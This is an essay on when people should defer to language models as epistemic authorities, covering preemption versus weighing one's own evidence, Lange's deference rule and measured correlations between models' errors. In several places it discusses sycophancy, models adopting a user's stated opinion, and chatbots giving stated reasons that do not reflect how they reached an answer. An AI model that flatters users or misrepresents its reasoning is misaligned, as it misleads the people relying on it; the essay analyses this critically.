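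A model's indifference to truth matters more on questions where nobody has measured its accuracy. A person who cares about the truth may look things up, admit ignorance or correct herself later. A system that only produces likely text will be right where likely text is true. Likely text can be false on an obscure topic, as it was with bixonimania, or when a user wants the model to agree. Indifference is therefore a good reason not to assume that a model that does well on common questions will also do well on rare ones, but a much weaker reason to reject the kind of answer that researchers have tested thoroughly.

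Training that rewards correct answers also weakens the charge that language models are indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues suggest that training may give a system something like an aim, much as selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood. They think ChatGPT's aim is to seem like a normal conversation partner. By the same reasoning, if developers train a model using automatic checks of its mathematics, its aim is much closer to being right.

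However, caring about the truth also includes not claiming to know what one doesn't, and the usual scoring of language models still rewards guessing. Advice about a headache also can't be checked automatically, so the charge that models are indifferent to the truth remains stronger there than in mathematics.

Wyatt proposes judging whether a model's output is bullshit by its quality instead of the speaker's attitude. This test seems more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because she can find evidence about quality without settling whether models have intentions.

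Landes takes a stricter view, that people should use models only for things they can check for themselves. In one of his examples, a bored visitor to an art museum tries to sound clever by saying that the village in a Monet painting shows both stasis and change. His companion looks closely and decides that this is true. She has learned something from bullshit, because she no longer depends on his word. Landes thinks people can learn from models in the same way, by running the code a model writes or thinking through its moral arguments.

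This is good advice when checking is easy. But Landes counts a subject as within a person's "epistemic reach" even if learning it would take years of training, as physics would. The woman with the headache doesn't have time to learn neurology before morning. A rule that allows only answers she can check tonight would exclude the ones she most needs, even from a model with an excellent record, and few people could follow such a rule with their doctors.

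### Who is responsible for the answer

Mizrahi also argues that models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for their outputs. Sparrow and colleagues explain in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) why this might affect what people should believe as well as whom they should blame. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat making a claim as an action, so only someone who can be responsible for actions can give reasons in a discussion. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" justify belief only if people accept responsibility for them.

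Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI systems whose workings nobody can follow don't fit the view of trust that philosophers largely share. On that view, scientists who depend on one another's work need to trust one another, and trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for what they do.

A doctor's accountability is evidence that she is reliable, because it gives her a motive to get the diagnosis right. A good record on similar cases can also be evidence of reliability. A source that is right 95% of the time gives a better reason for belief than one that is right 80% of the time, even if only the less accurate source is accountable.

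Accountability also gives an injured patient someone to complain to or claim compensation from, and accuracy can't replace that. A clinic could provide this by offering a chatbot to its patients and accepting liability for the chatbot's advice.

Sparrow and colleagues' conclusion implies that a clinic's chatbot could justify a patient's belief if the clinic accepts liability for it, but that the same model could not if nobody were responsible for it. This is hard to accept if the patient knows that both versions are equally accurate. It makes more sense if she doesn't know how accurate they are, because a clinic that accepts liability has probably checked its chatbot's accuracy.

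### Testimony or a reading from an instrument

If nobody vouches for a model's answer, it may not be testimony. Bell notes that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current models probably lack. Some philosophers therefore compare the answer to a reading from an instrument, such as a thermometer.

If a language model's answer is testimony, the user has to consider the speaker. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, describes Elizabeth Fricker's view that a speaker is trustworthy if she is sincere and competent, and that a listener should look for the best explanation of why she said it. For example, a friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, may be confused, or may really have seen them.

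The concept of sincerity is hard to apply to a model, but it still helps to ask what best explains its answer. If a model's answer is that a user's headache can wait, the explanation may be that medical sources agree, that the model found one poor web page, or that the user made it clear she hoped to stay home.

The classification matters more for people who reject Fricker's view and think that listeners may believe what they are told unless something counts against it. If models don't give testimony, this permission doesn't cover them, and the woman needs positive evidence that the model is reliable. DuVall concludes that models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but not credible ordinary testifiers, and that beliefs based merely on a model's word are unjustified. In the introduction to the thesis, DuVall is less strict and allows people to trust a model as an ordinary testifier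 if they do a lot of work to assess it, which seems more reasonable.

The user of an instrument needs to know what it measures, when it works and how to use it. So the woman with the headache would need to find out whether anyone has tested the model on questions like hers, and to describe her symptoms to it fully.

A language model's past success can justify relying on it for similar questions, though it supports less confidence about unfamiliar ones. Duede argues that past success alone can't justify the belief that a deep learning model, such as a language model, is reliable. The argument has some merit, because people can't predict a language model's failures nearly as well as those of a simple instrument. They know why the liquid in a thermometer rises, for example, so they can predict that a hot drink will spoil the reading. But doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone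 explained how it relieves pain, and its record gave them good reason to.

A thermometer gives the same reading whatever the patient hopes, while a language model's answer may change with how she words her question or what opinion she expresses. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, argues that instruments that learn from data now do some of the reasoning that scientists used to do. This blurs the line between instruments and agents, even if AI systems are not agents in a strong sense.

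Boisseau (2026) argues against comparing AI with human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the same thing could be both a scientific instrument and an expert, so a language model may be both.

If they are right, users should ask how the model was tested, as they would with an instrument, and whether it is biased, as they would with an expert. A model can do well in tests and still flatter its user.

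### Credibility and trustworthiness

In the talk *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposes that developers make models credible as well as trustworthy. Philosophers often define trustworthiness as reliability plus something else, usually goodwill. A model has no goodwill, so people who call for trustworthy AI tend to ask that it follow ethical values instead. Löschke thinks this standard is too broad for an adviser on a particular subject.

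A credible adviser knows the subject and is truthful, but doesn't have to consider everything that would be good for the person asking. Suppose the woman with the headache is also looking after a small child. A trustworthy adviser would take the child into account and try to work out what she should do overall, while a credible one would only need to tell her how dangerous her symptoms are and leave the decision to her. She could then accept the model's theoretical authority without giving it practical authority.

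Since models can't be truthful in the way people are, Löschke sets out three requirements for their design:

- A model should not nudge users toward a particular course of action.
- It should not tell them what they want to hear.
- It should not pretend to have expertise it lacks. It should make clear which subjects it covers and where its information is unreliable.

The requirements about flattery and false expertise address known problems. The requirement about nudging needs an exception, or at least a narrow reading. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate urgency even with a model's help. Someone with signs of a hemorrhage needs a clear instruction to get emergency care, with the reason for it, because a neutral list of considerations could be dangerous.

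*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) keeps the word "trustworthy" but defines it partly in similar terms, as competence, falsifiability and virtuous behavior. It also calls for technical systems that trace and verify information, which are useful because a user can't tell from a truthful tone alone whether a claim is true.

Löschke also thinks people should weigh AI advice together with their own reasons instead of letting it replace those reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat human experts' advice the same way.

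### Which disagreements are only about words

Suppose two people agree on how often a model is right about headaches, which cases it gets wrong and who is liable for its mistakes, but one calls it an authority and the other a useful instrument. If they would give the woman the same advice, they disagree only about which word to use.

Much of the dispute over Hauswald's definition seems to be of this kind. Bell suggests there may be no fact about what an epistemic authority is, because philosophers created the category for their own purposes and can define it differently.

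New definitions can also leave out cases that matter. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that expresses a claim, seems like human testimony and has no human directly involved in producing it. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. The professor realizes a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony, because the student selected it.

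Bell prefers to keep the existing concepts and treat a model like a human testifier, unless it clearly differs in a way that matters to the question. He adapts three conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The model and the human must have similar observable features, those features must explain the conclusion in the human case, and no known difference may undermine the same conclusion for the model.

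Some of the evidence Goldman proposes for choosing between human experts, such as track records, biases and agreement, is also available for chatbots. Bell thinks differences such as a model's lack of sincerity don't affect the choice, so the same kinds of evidence should help people choose between chatbots.

That is plausible for track records, but agreement between chatbots counts for less, since Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots tend to fail on the same prompts. Bell also says that humans are vulnerable to the consequences of a mistake and models are not. This difference may matter when choosing between a doctor and a model, because the doctor's vulnerability is a reason to be careful.

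Other disagreements clearly affect what the woman should do. If the model's answer is that the headache can wait and she can't check this, Landes would tell her not to believe it just because it came from the model. Sparrow and colleagues would ask whether anyone accepts responsibility for the answer. On Hauswald's account, she could believe it if the model is reliable enough on such questions, but she would need to know how to establish that reliability.

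### A fair trial against human experts

Another argument for relying on models doesn't depend on whether they count as authorities. Human experts have biases and conflicts of interest, and many people can't reach one. Models are much easier to reach and keep improving, so they should be tested fairly against human experts, even if many complaints about them are justified now. People who make this argument want to experiment with models and the institutions around them, instead of dismissing models or letting professionals control access to them.

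The comparison with real experts is reasonable. A doctor who relies on company-sponsored drug studies, like those in Goldman's example, may unknowingly pass on the studies' bias. But a model trained on the same studies may pass it on too, and the company that develops the model has its own interest in keeping users satisfied.

Easier access is also valuable only if people end up better informed. A trial that gave doctors and models the same written cases would miss the difficulties Bean and colleagues found when people used models themselves. A fairer trial would compare people who have a model with people who have the help they would otherwise get, and would count dangerous mistakes separately from harmless ones. Such a trial could show that a model is worth using for someone who would otherwise use a search engine, even if it does worse than a doctor who can be reached by phone at night.

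## How much weight a model's answer should get against one's own reasons

Suppose a fair trial showed that a model judges headaches more reliably than the people who have them. A woman asks it about her headache, and its answer is that she can wait until morning. But she has reasons to doubt this answer. The pain is unlike any she has had before, and her aunt died of a brain hemorrhage. She can set these reasons aside and believe the answer, or weigh them against it. Philosophers have debated the same choice for patients who have reasons to doubt a doctor's answer, and much of that debate applies to any source more reliable than the person asking.

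### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons on the question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski set it out in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that an authority's belief gives her a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" rather than just adding to them.

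The idea comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late for work. She knows she is late, but this doesn't affect what she does. If the woman with the headache treated the model this way, she would still remember her aunt, but the memory would not affect whether she believed the headache could wait.

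Zagzebski thinks people should defer like this only when they judge, as carefully as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves. A machine can meet that condition. Zagzebski counts GPS navigation systems as authorities, though she thinks human authority is stronger because it also involves a relationship of trust.

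The main argument for preemption is about track records. Raz imagines someone who is wrong more often than an authority on some range of questions, and who gives the authority's opinion extra weight but still sometimes sides with herself. She makes as few mistakes as the authority when she follows it and more when she goes against it. Her record can therefore match the authority's only if she follows it every time.

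Zagzebski also cites research on rats, described in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### A model that is right 95% of the time

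A small calculation shows how much of the track-record argument holds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are equally likely at the start. On such questions the model is right 95% of the time and the user 70%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the user is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the share of questions in each case:

| | User right | User wrong |
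|---|---|---|
| Model right | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| Model wrong | 3.5% | 1.5% |

They disagree on 28.5 + 3.5 = 32% of questions. In those cases, the model is right

28.5 / 32 ≈ 89% of the time.

They agree on the other 68%, and then they are right

66.5 / 68 ≈ 98% of the time.

The user should therefore accept the model's answer even when she disagrees with it. If she sided with herself in a random fifth of the disagreements, she would be right on only

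66.5 + 0.8 × 28.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 90% of questions, instead of 95%.

The woman should favor her own view only if she is more reliable than the model on that question. The model's odds of being right are 95 to 5, or 19, and hers are 70 to 30, or about 2.3, so when they disagree, the odds in the model's favor are 19 / 2.3, or about 8 to 1. The odds would favor her only if she were right more than 95% of the time. She may well be that reliable about whether she hit her head yesterday, but not about which headaches are dangerous.

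Her own view also affects how confident she should be in the model's answer. If she let that answer replace her own reasons, she would be 95% confident in it whether or not she had agreed. That is correct on average, but too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. The chance that the model is wrong is about 2% when they agree and 11% when they don't. An 11% chance of a hemorrhage is a good reason to go to the hospital, even though the model is probably right that she could wait. These figures assume that the two answers start out equally likely. Most real headaches are harmless, but her disagreement would still raise the risk.

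She can also use disagreement to choose which answers to check. The 32% of questions on which she disagrees contain 70% of the model's errors (3.5 out of every 5). If she took only those questions to a doctor who always got them right, the remaining error rate would be 1.5%.

A person who disagrees with an authority would sometimes do best to suspend judgment. Zagzebski discusses an objection of this kind from Arnon Keren, who otherwise agrees with her about preemption. Keren points out that suspending judgment at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, so a person does best to believe when the authority believes and to suspend judgment when the authority does.

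But a model doesn't take the user's disagreement into account unless she mentions it. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, so answering is worthwhile only with more than 90% confidence. The model should answer, because it is 95% reliable. But if the user disagrees, her confidence in the model's answer should be only 89%, so she should suspend judgment. Over 100 questions, always following the model would score 95 − 9 × 5 = 50 points, while suspending judgment after every disagreement would score 66.5 − 9 × 1.5 = 53. Keren is right in this case, though the gain is small.

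These results depend on the user's and the model's errors being independent, and sycophancy can make them dependent. Suppose the user states her opinion first, and the model adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. They now agree on 84% of questions, but their shared answer is right only 68.25 / 84 ≈ 81% of the time instead of 98%. She would do better to ask the model before giving her opinion.

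### Weighing one's own reasons

The total-evidence view is that people should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. Lackey defends it by comparing experts to advisers. At a trial, experts testify for both sides, and the jurors weigh that testimony along with the other evidence. If an expert's word replaced all other reasons, the jury would have little to do.

Lackey argues that a good track record doesn't require preemption, because a person can keep all her reasons and still find that the authority's word outweighs them every time. In the example, the user who weighs everything correctly sides with the model in every disagreement, so she is right 95% of the time, just as she would be if she had set her own view aside. The track-record argument therefore supports following a more reliable source, but not discarding one's own reasons.

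Lackey also suggests that people could beat the authority's record by following it except when they know, or are certain, that it is wrong. This works if they do know, but feeling certain is not enough, because the exceptions improve the record only if the person is right about them more often than the authority is. If the woman is right 80% of the time when she feels certain about a medical question, overruling the model in those cases will make her record worse.

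The hardest cases for preemption are those in which an authority gives outrageous advice. Zagzebski argues that when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills, the advice defeats the patient's belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey asks how the advice could seem outrageous if, as preemption requires, the patient's own knowledge of pills no longer counts. To notice that something is wrong, the patient has to compare the advice with what she already knows, and so weigh it. This seems right, and it matters for language models because an absurd answer may be the only warning a user gets.

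Defenders of preemption have since tried to explain how people can catch such mistakes. Jäger reports that Thomas Grundmann would let a layperson reject a claim if other authorities disagree, it contains a logical error, or it conflicts with what is known in another field. Grundmann also warns, in *Preemptive Authority*, that some expert judgments that sound outrageous are true. For example, some doctors successfully treat peanut allergies by feeding patients small amounts of peanut.

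Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) gives the fullest recent defense of preemption. Grundmann treats an expert's testimony as a higher-order defeater, a reason to stop relying on one's own reasoning about the question. That would be correct for someone whose opinion is no better than a coin toss. If the user in the example were right 50% of the time, the model would be right in 95% of cases whether or not she agreed with it. But an opinion that is right 70% of the time contains some information, which she loses if she ignores her own reasoning.

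Jäger describes a moderate position that he shares with Katherine Dormandy and others. They accept that preemption can be appropriate when a person is completely clueless and the authority is highly reliable, but they object to making it a general rule. Dormandy argues that when a patient has a good reason of her own for a belief and learns that an authority shares it, the two reasons together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. This matches the rise from 95% to 98% in the example.

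Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same evidence twice, because the authority has probably already considered the patient's reason. Jäger answers that learning that an authority relies on the same reason is new information, since it suggests the reason is good. But this doesn't show that the patient should add the full weight of her own reason again. If she and the model both rely on the same web page, their errors are not independent, so their agreement should raise her confidence by much less than three points. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey sensibly concludes that people should not adopt a policy of always adding their reasons or always replacing them.

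A person may also have a good reason that the authority has missed. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. The woman can check this more easily with a model, by typing that her aunt died of a hemorrhage and seeing whether the answer changes.

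### Lange's rule for AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems, assuming that some of them can be authorities. Lange sees why preemption is tempting for AI systems, which don't get tired, can improve faster than a human expert, and face no social or economic pressure. The last point doesn't hold for commercial chatbots, since their companies want users to keep coming back. Lange still rejects preemption, and thinks three of the usual objections to it are stronger for AI than for people.

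One objection to deferring is that authorities overlook things. Lange worries that an AI system's good record will make it seem infallible, so that users assume it has already considered their reasons. Few people say they trust chatbots that much, but many follow wrong answers anyway, so they may behave as if the chatbot had considered everything.

Lange also raises Lackey's objection that preemption can trap people in irrational communities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth. Jäger replies that such leaders are not real authorities because they are not better placed to know, but this doesn't help the follower notice the mistake. Lange thinks AI makes the mistake harder to notice, because it can shape what people see without their knowledge and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. But developers can have a language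 model express doubt, so this part of the problem depends on how they design it.

Lange also worries that people will give up their own reasons and get none in return. A doctor who simply accepts an AI system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan led to it. This worry applies more to image-recognition software than to chatbots, which usually give reasons. But a chatbot's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, so the doctor could still be misled about what the diagnosis is based on.

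Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view with a rule for applying it. Users should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

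Otherwise, they should defer. Lange argues that this approach keeps people mentally involved, which should help professionals keep their skills. Lange also argues that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't rest on ethics alone, because someone has to notice when a condition applies.

### Whether users can apply the rule

A person who needs a model's help may be unable to tell whether Lange's conditions hold. A general chatbot has no clearly marked domain, and a subject that looks safe can contain questions it answers badly. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a similar problem with people, in which an expert on a subject can lack authority on one question within it because her belief about that question is badly founded. A model might answer most questions about headaches well but fail on the urgent ones, and a user could not see this from its answers about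 ordinary migraines.

Recurring errors are hard to detect from a few conversations. Suppose a user could check ten answers perfectly. A model that is right 95% of the time would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would have about a 35% chance. A perfect run of ten is therefore weak evidence of which model she has. Most users can't check even ten medical answers, so they would have to rely on published tests.

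Disagreement between authorities is easier to notice, but only for someone who can consult a second authority. The woman can't reach a doctor at night. A second chatbot may well share the first one's errors, though if the two disagree, she has a reason to be cautious.

The condition about new evidence suits laypeople best, because they know things about themselves that a model doesn't. Lange suggests giving the model this information and asking again. But the user has to recognize which facts matter, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment often left out relevant ones. A model that asks good questions would help more than a rule for the user to follow.

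When none of the conditions seems to apply, Lange's rule comes close to preemption, because the user defers and her own opinion doesn't affect which answer she accepts. Defenders of preemption could also accept most of the conditions, since they already agree that an authority's word counts only within its domain and only while there is good reason to think it reliable, and Grundmann allows laypeople to take account of disagreement among experts. The clearest remaining difference is over the user's own evidence. Even there, Jäger reports that Constantin and Grundmann make an exception for a layperson who can check a claim at least as well as the expert can. For example, if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye and the layperson sees nothing in a clear sky, she may trust her eyes.

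Lange's rule also gives too little guidance about confidence. In the example, the user who disagrees with the model may have no new evidence and no sign of bias, so under the rule she should defer. That is right, but she should accept the model's answer with 89% confidence instead of 95%. If she can't estimate such numbers, she can still treat a disagreement as a reason to get a second opinion when a mistake would be serious.

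Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need a record of sustained accuracy, regular checks and some way for users to spot when a condition applies, and narrow medical-imaging systems come closest. So the rule doesn't support deferring to most chatbots by default. But a source can deserve considerable weight without being an authority. If a model is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the model is still right in about 63% of their disagreements. The total-evidence view can account for this because it gives an answer gradually more weight as the reliability of its source rises.

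### Understanding the answer

People often want more from an expert than a correct verdict. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that preemption leaves out understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including how strongly each reason counts for or against a claim. A good teacher wants pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, not to drop their own reasons and copy the right answer. Jäger calls someone who helps others in this way a Socratic authority, after Socrates, who could improve people's thinking without knowing the answer himself.

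Lackey similarly expects an expert to be able to explain her advice. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she knows this only because a colleague mentioned it, without giving details of the test results. Although she knows the diagnosis is correct, she can't answer the patient's questions about it, so Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it as his doctor.

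A model can answer follow-up questions at any length, which makes it useful as a Socratic authority. But the same ability makes another of Lackey's suggestions risky. She thinks a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still judge who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. These qualities are of some use in choosing between human experts, but a model can appear to have all of them while its answer is wrong, so they are poor grounds for choosing a model over a doctor.

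A person can defer to an answer and still want to understand it. The woman with the headache can accept being told to go to the hospital and ask why on the way. Understanding matters more for a patient with a chronic illness, who will face many small decisions and can't ask about each one. It also matters for anyone who has to explain or defend a decision to others.

### Being able to change one's mind

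Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. His main example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to give the belief up. Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI could make this harder for her:

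- Someone could use AI to target her with racist propaganda.
- Social media algorithms could leave her in an epistemic bubble, where she seldom meets opposing views.
- AI could make statistics the default kind of knowledge. Claire might see a correlation between skin color and success in her society and keep her belief, although the correlation doesn't show that skin color causes success.

In each case Claire is still free to change her mind, but it takes more effort. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts certain products in prominent places. Nobody forces customers to buy them, but the layout affects what they choose.

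Coeckelbergh argues that this could happen, mainly on social media, but doesn't measure how often it does. A chatbot could also help Claire, since it may be the easiest place to find evidence against the racist belief if everyone around her shares it. The conversations that Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested did lead people to doubt conspiracy theories they had believed. But a sycophantic model would reinforce the belief if her question showed what she wanted to hear.

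Zagzebski would deny that deference in itself reduces a person's control over her beliefs. She thinks that someone who governs herself well will sometimes believe an authority, because a careful person who wants the truth will see that others are sometimes more likely to have it. This argument is persuasive for someone who has looked at a model's record and decided to rely on it, but it applies less well to someone who drifted into relying on a model without ever asking whether she should.

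Lackey warns that a person who sets aside all other evidence in favor of an authority may have little basis for deciding what to believe if she later stops trusting that authority. Over the years, she may have missed opposing arguments and never drawn conclusions of her own. The same could happen to someone who learns that a model she relied on for investment advice was biased. If she had kept her own reasons and noted where they differed from the model's, she would know which beliefs to reconsider first.

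### Moral questions

The calculation with 95% and 70% can't be done for most moral questions, because people don't agree on a set of right answers against which to measure a model's accuracy. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is right, and that moral expertise has no such check. Anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly, but no comparable event will settle who was right about abortion. Some people or models might reliably give correct moral advice, but others would have no uncontroversial way to identify them.

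Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer on moral questions even to other people. Zagzebski thinks they may, for the same reasons as on other subjects, but she holds that nobody can gain moral understanding just by being told. This exception matters if a person needs to know why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong. Someone who apologizes only because a friend told her to may do the right thing without understanding what she did to the other person, and she may make the same mistake in a slightly different situation.

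The case for moral deference is strongest when people have reason to distrust their own judgment. Lackey imagines someone who knows she is bad at recognizing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions, her bias may also affect how she weighs them. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, argues that advice is useful in such cases partly because it ends reflection that could turn into making excuses.

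This argument would support deferring to a model that was less biased than the user. But people are most likely to be biased about their own conflicts, and in those cases a sycophantic model would give them the excuses that Sliwa wants advice to cut short. A user could reduce the sycophancy by not revealing which side of the conflict she is on, though she might still leave out facts that count against her.

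Many moral decisions also depend on facts, and people can defer about those without handing over the moral judgment. Lackey uses Goldman's distinction between a field's main questions and questions about the existing evidence and arguments. People who disagree about abortion can still agree on which considerations are relevant, and a model can help someone find considerations she had missed. A daughter deciding whether her father should stay on a ventilator might reasonably rely on a well-tested model for how often patients like him recover, but her own knowledge of him is probably a much better guide to what he would have wanted than the model's answer.

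## How a person could tell that deferring to a model is warranted

Lange's conditions describe when to stop deferring to an AI system, but a person also needs a reason to start. Bell argues that someone choosing between two chatbots on a subject she knows little about is in nearly the same position as Goldman's novice choosing between two experts. All five of Goldman's kinds of evidence apply to language models, but some are much weaker than they are for people, and a user can collect very little of the evidence herself.

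### Track record

In Goldman's example, a novice can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse on the day it is due. A user can build up a small record of a chatbot's accuracy in the same way, by finding out whether the repair it suggested fixed the car or whether a shop was open on Sunday as it said. Advice about a headache is seldom so easy to check, so the user needs other people's tests of the chatbot for that.

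A test result applies to a person's question only if the test resembles that question in the ways that affect accuracy, such as subject, language, how recent the facts are and whether the model could search the web. Who described the case to the model also matters, since Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores hardly predicted how well its users did.

The result must also be for the model she is using. Bell lists further training among the features of AI systems that have no human counterpart, but doesn't think any of these features affect the choice between two systems. Further training seems to, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name, while a doctor with a good ten-year record is still the same doctor. The new model is usually better overall, but it may not be better on her subject.

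A model's average accuracy can hide poor performance in a particular area. Suppose that 3 in 100 of the headaches people ask about are dangerous. A model that always advised waiting would be right 97% of the time but would miss every emergency. Someone with a headache needs to know how often a model misses dangerous cases, which can't be worked out from its overall accuracy.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) measured how much models' accuracy varies with the amount of text about a subject. The researchers asked models about stock market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a great deal about the stock market, less about any one game and almost nothing about an old lottery draw. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement in 3% of cases for the stock market, 17% for basketball and 40%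 for the lottery. The average, 20%, is far too high for the stock market and far too low for the lottery.

The models apparently couldn't search the web. Few people need the lottery numbers from 2003, but a rare drug or a small town's parking rules may be covered just as thinly, and a user can often guess that they are.

### What agreement between two models is worth

If two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often they are both wrong on the same question.

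| | Independent errors | Each errs in 60% of the cases where the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Only one right | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance the answer is right if they agree | 81 / 82 = 98.8% | 86 / 92 = 93.5% |

Agreement between models cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2% if their errors are independent, but only to 6.5% if they share errors. Models that share errors also agree more often.

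Goldman gives a general condition for when a second opinion adds anything. The second source must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. In the right-hand column, the second model agrees in 86 / 90 ≈ 96% of the cases where the first is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. The odds that the first is right therefore rise from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.956 / 0.6 ≈ 14.3 to 1,

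which is 93.5% again. If the second model simply copied the first, it would agree every time, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

A source can meet Goldman's condition by reaching its view separately, or by hearing the first source's reasons and looking hard for objections. He warns that people in one field often share influences even if they never talk to each other. Language models also share influences, because developers train them on much of the same text.

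### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects shared errors to the correlation between them:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors. In the example above, 6% = 1% + ρ × 9%, so ρ is about 0.56.

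Measured correlations are somewhat lower than in the example. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average of 0.46 among 15 models from nine companies on a mix of standard tests, and 0.38 on a harder test. On the mix, pairs from different companies were nearly as correlated (0.46) as pairs from the same company (0.53). If two models are each right 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.46, a yes-or-no answer they agree on is 94.3% likely to be right, slightly more than the example's 93.5%.

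Agreement between models is more informative on questions with more than two possible answers, because models can be wrong in different ways. But they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (The 60% in the example is instead how often one model is wrong when the other is.) More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

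Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The human annotators' errors were less correlated. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

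Consulting several models does not help with a question that all of them fail. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%.

In practice, a user has to decide where to get a second answer. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compared several options using eight models and six sets of questions, and measured how often the second answer repeated the first one's mistake.

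| Source of the second answer | Repeated a wrong first answer |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 41–77% |
| Same model, with the question presented differently | 27–55% |
| A similar-sized model from another company | 19–44% |

Asking the same model again is the weakest way to check its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1, a much older model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

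Chejarla also combined two checks, presenting the question differently and asking another company's model. The first answers were wrong 23.6% of the time overall, but only 5.4% of the time when both checks agreed with them, which happened on 70% of questions. When only one check agreed, the first answer was wrong 45% of the time, so a single disagreement is a strong warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), or *Cross-Model Disagreement* for short, argues for using such warnings because a second model can reveal errors even when the first model is highly confident.

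The second model should also be accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models' judgments were read another way. Error rates mattered more than the difference in family. A user should choose the most accurate second model available and ask it the original question without showing it the first answer. Asking it to confirm the first answer is riskier, since GPT 5.4 rejected only 64% of the false statements in tests by Davidson and colleagues.

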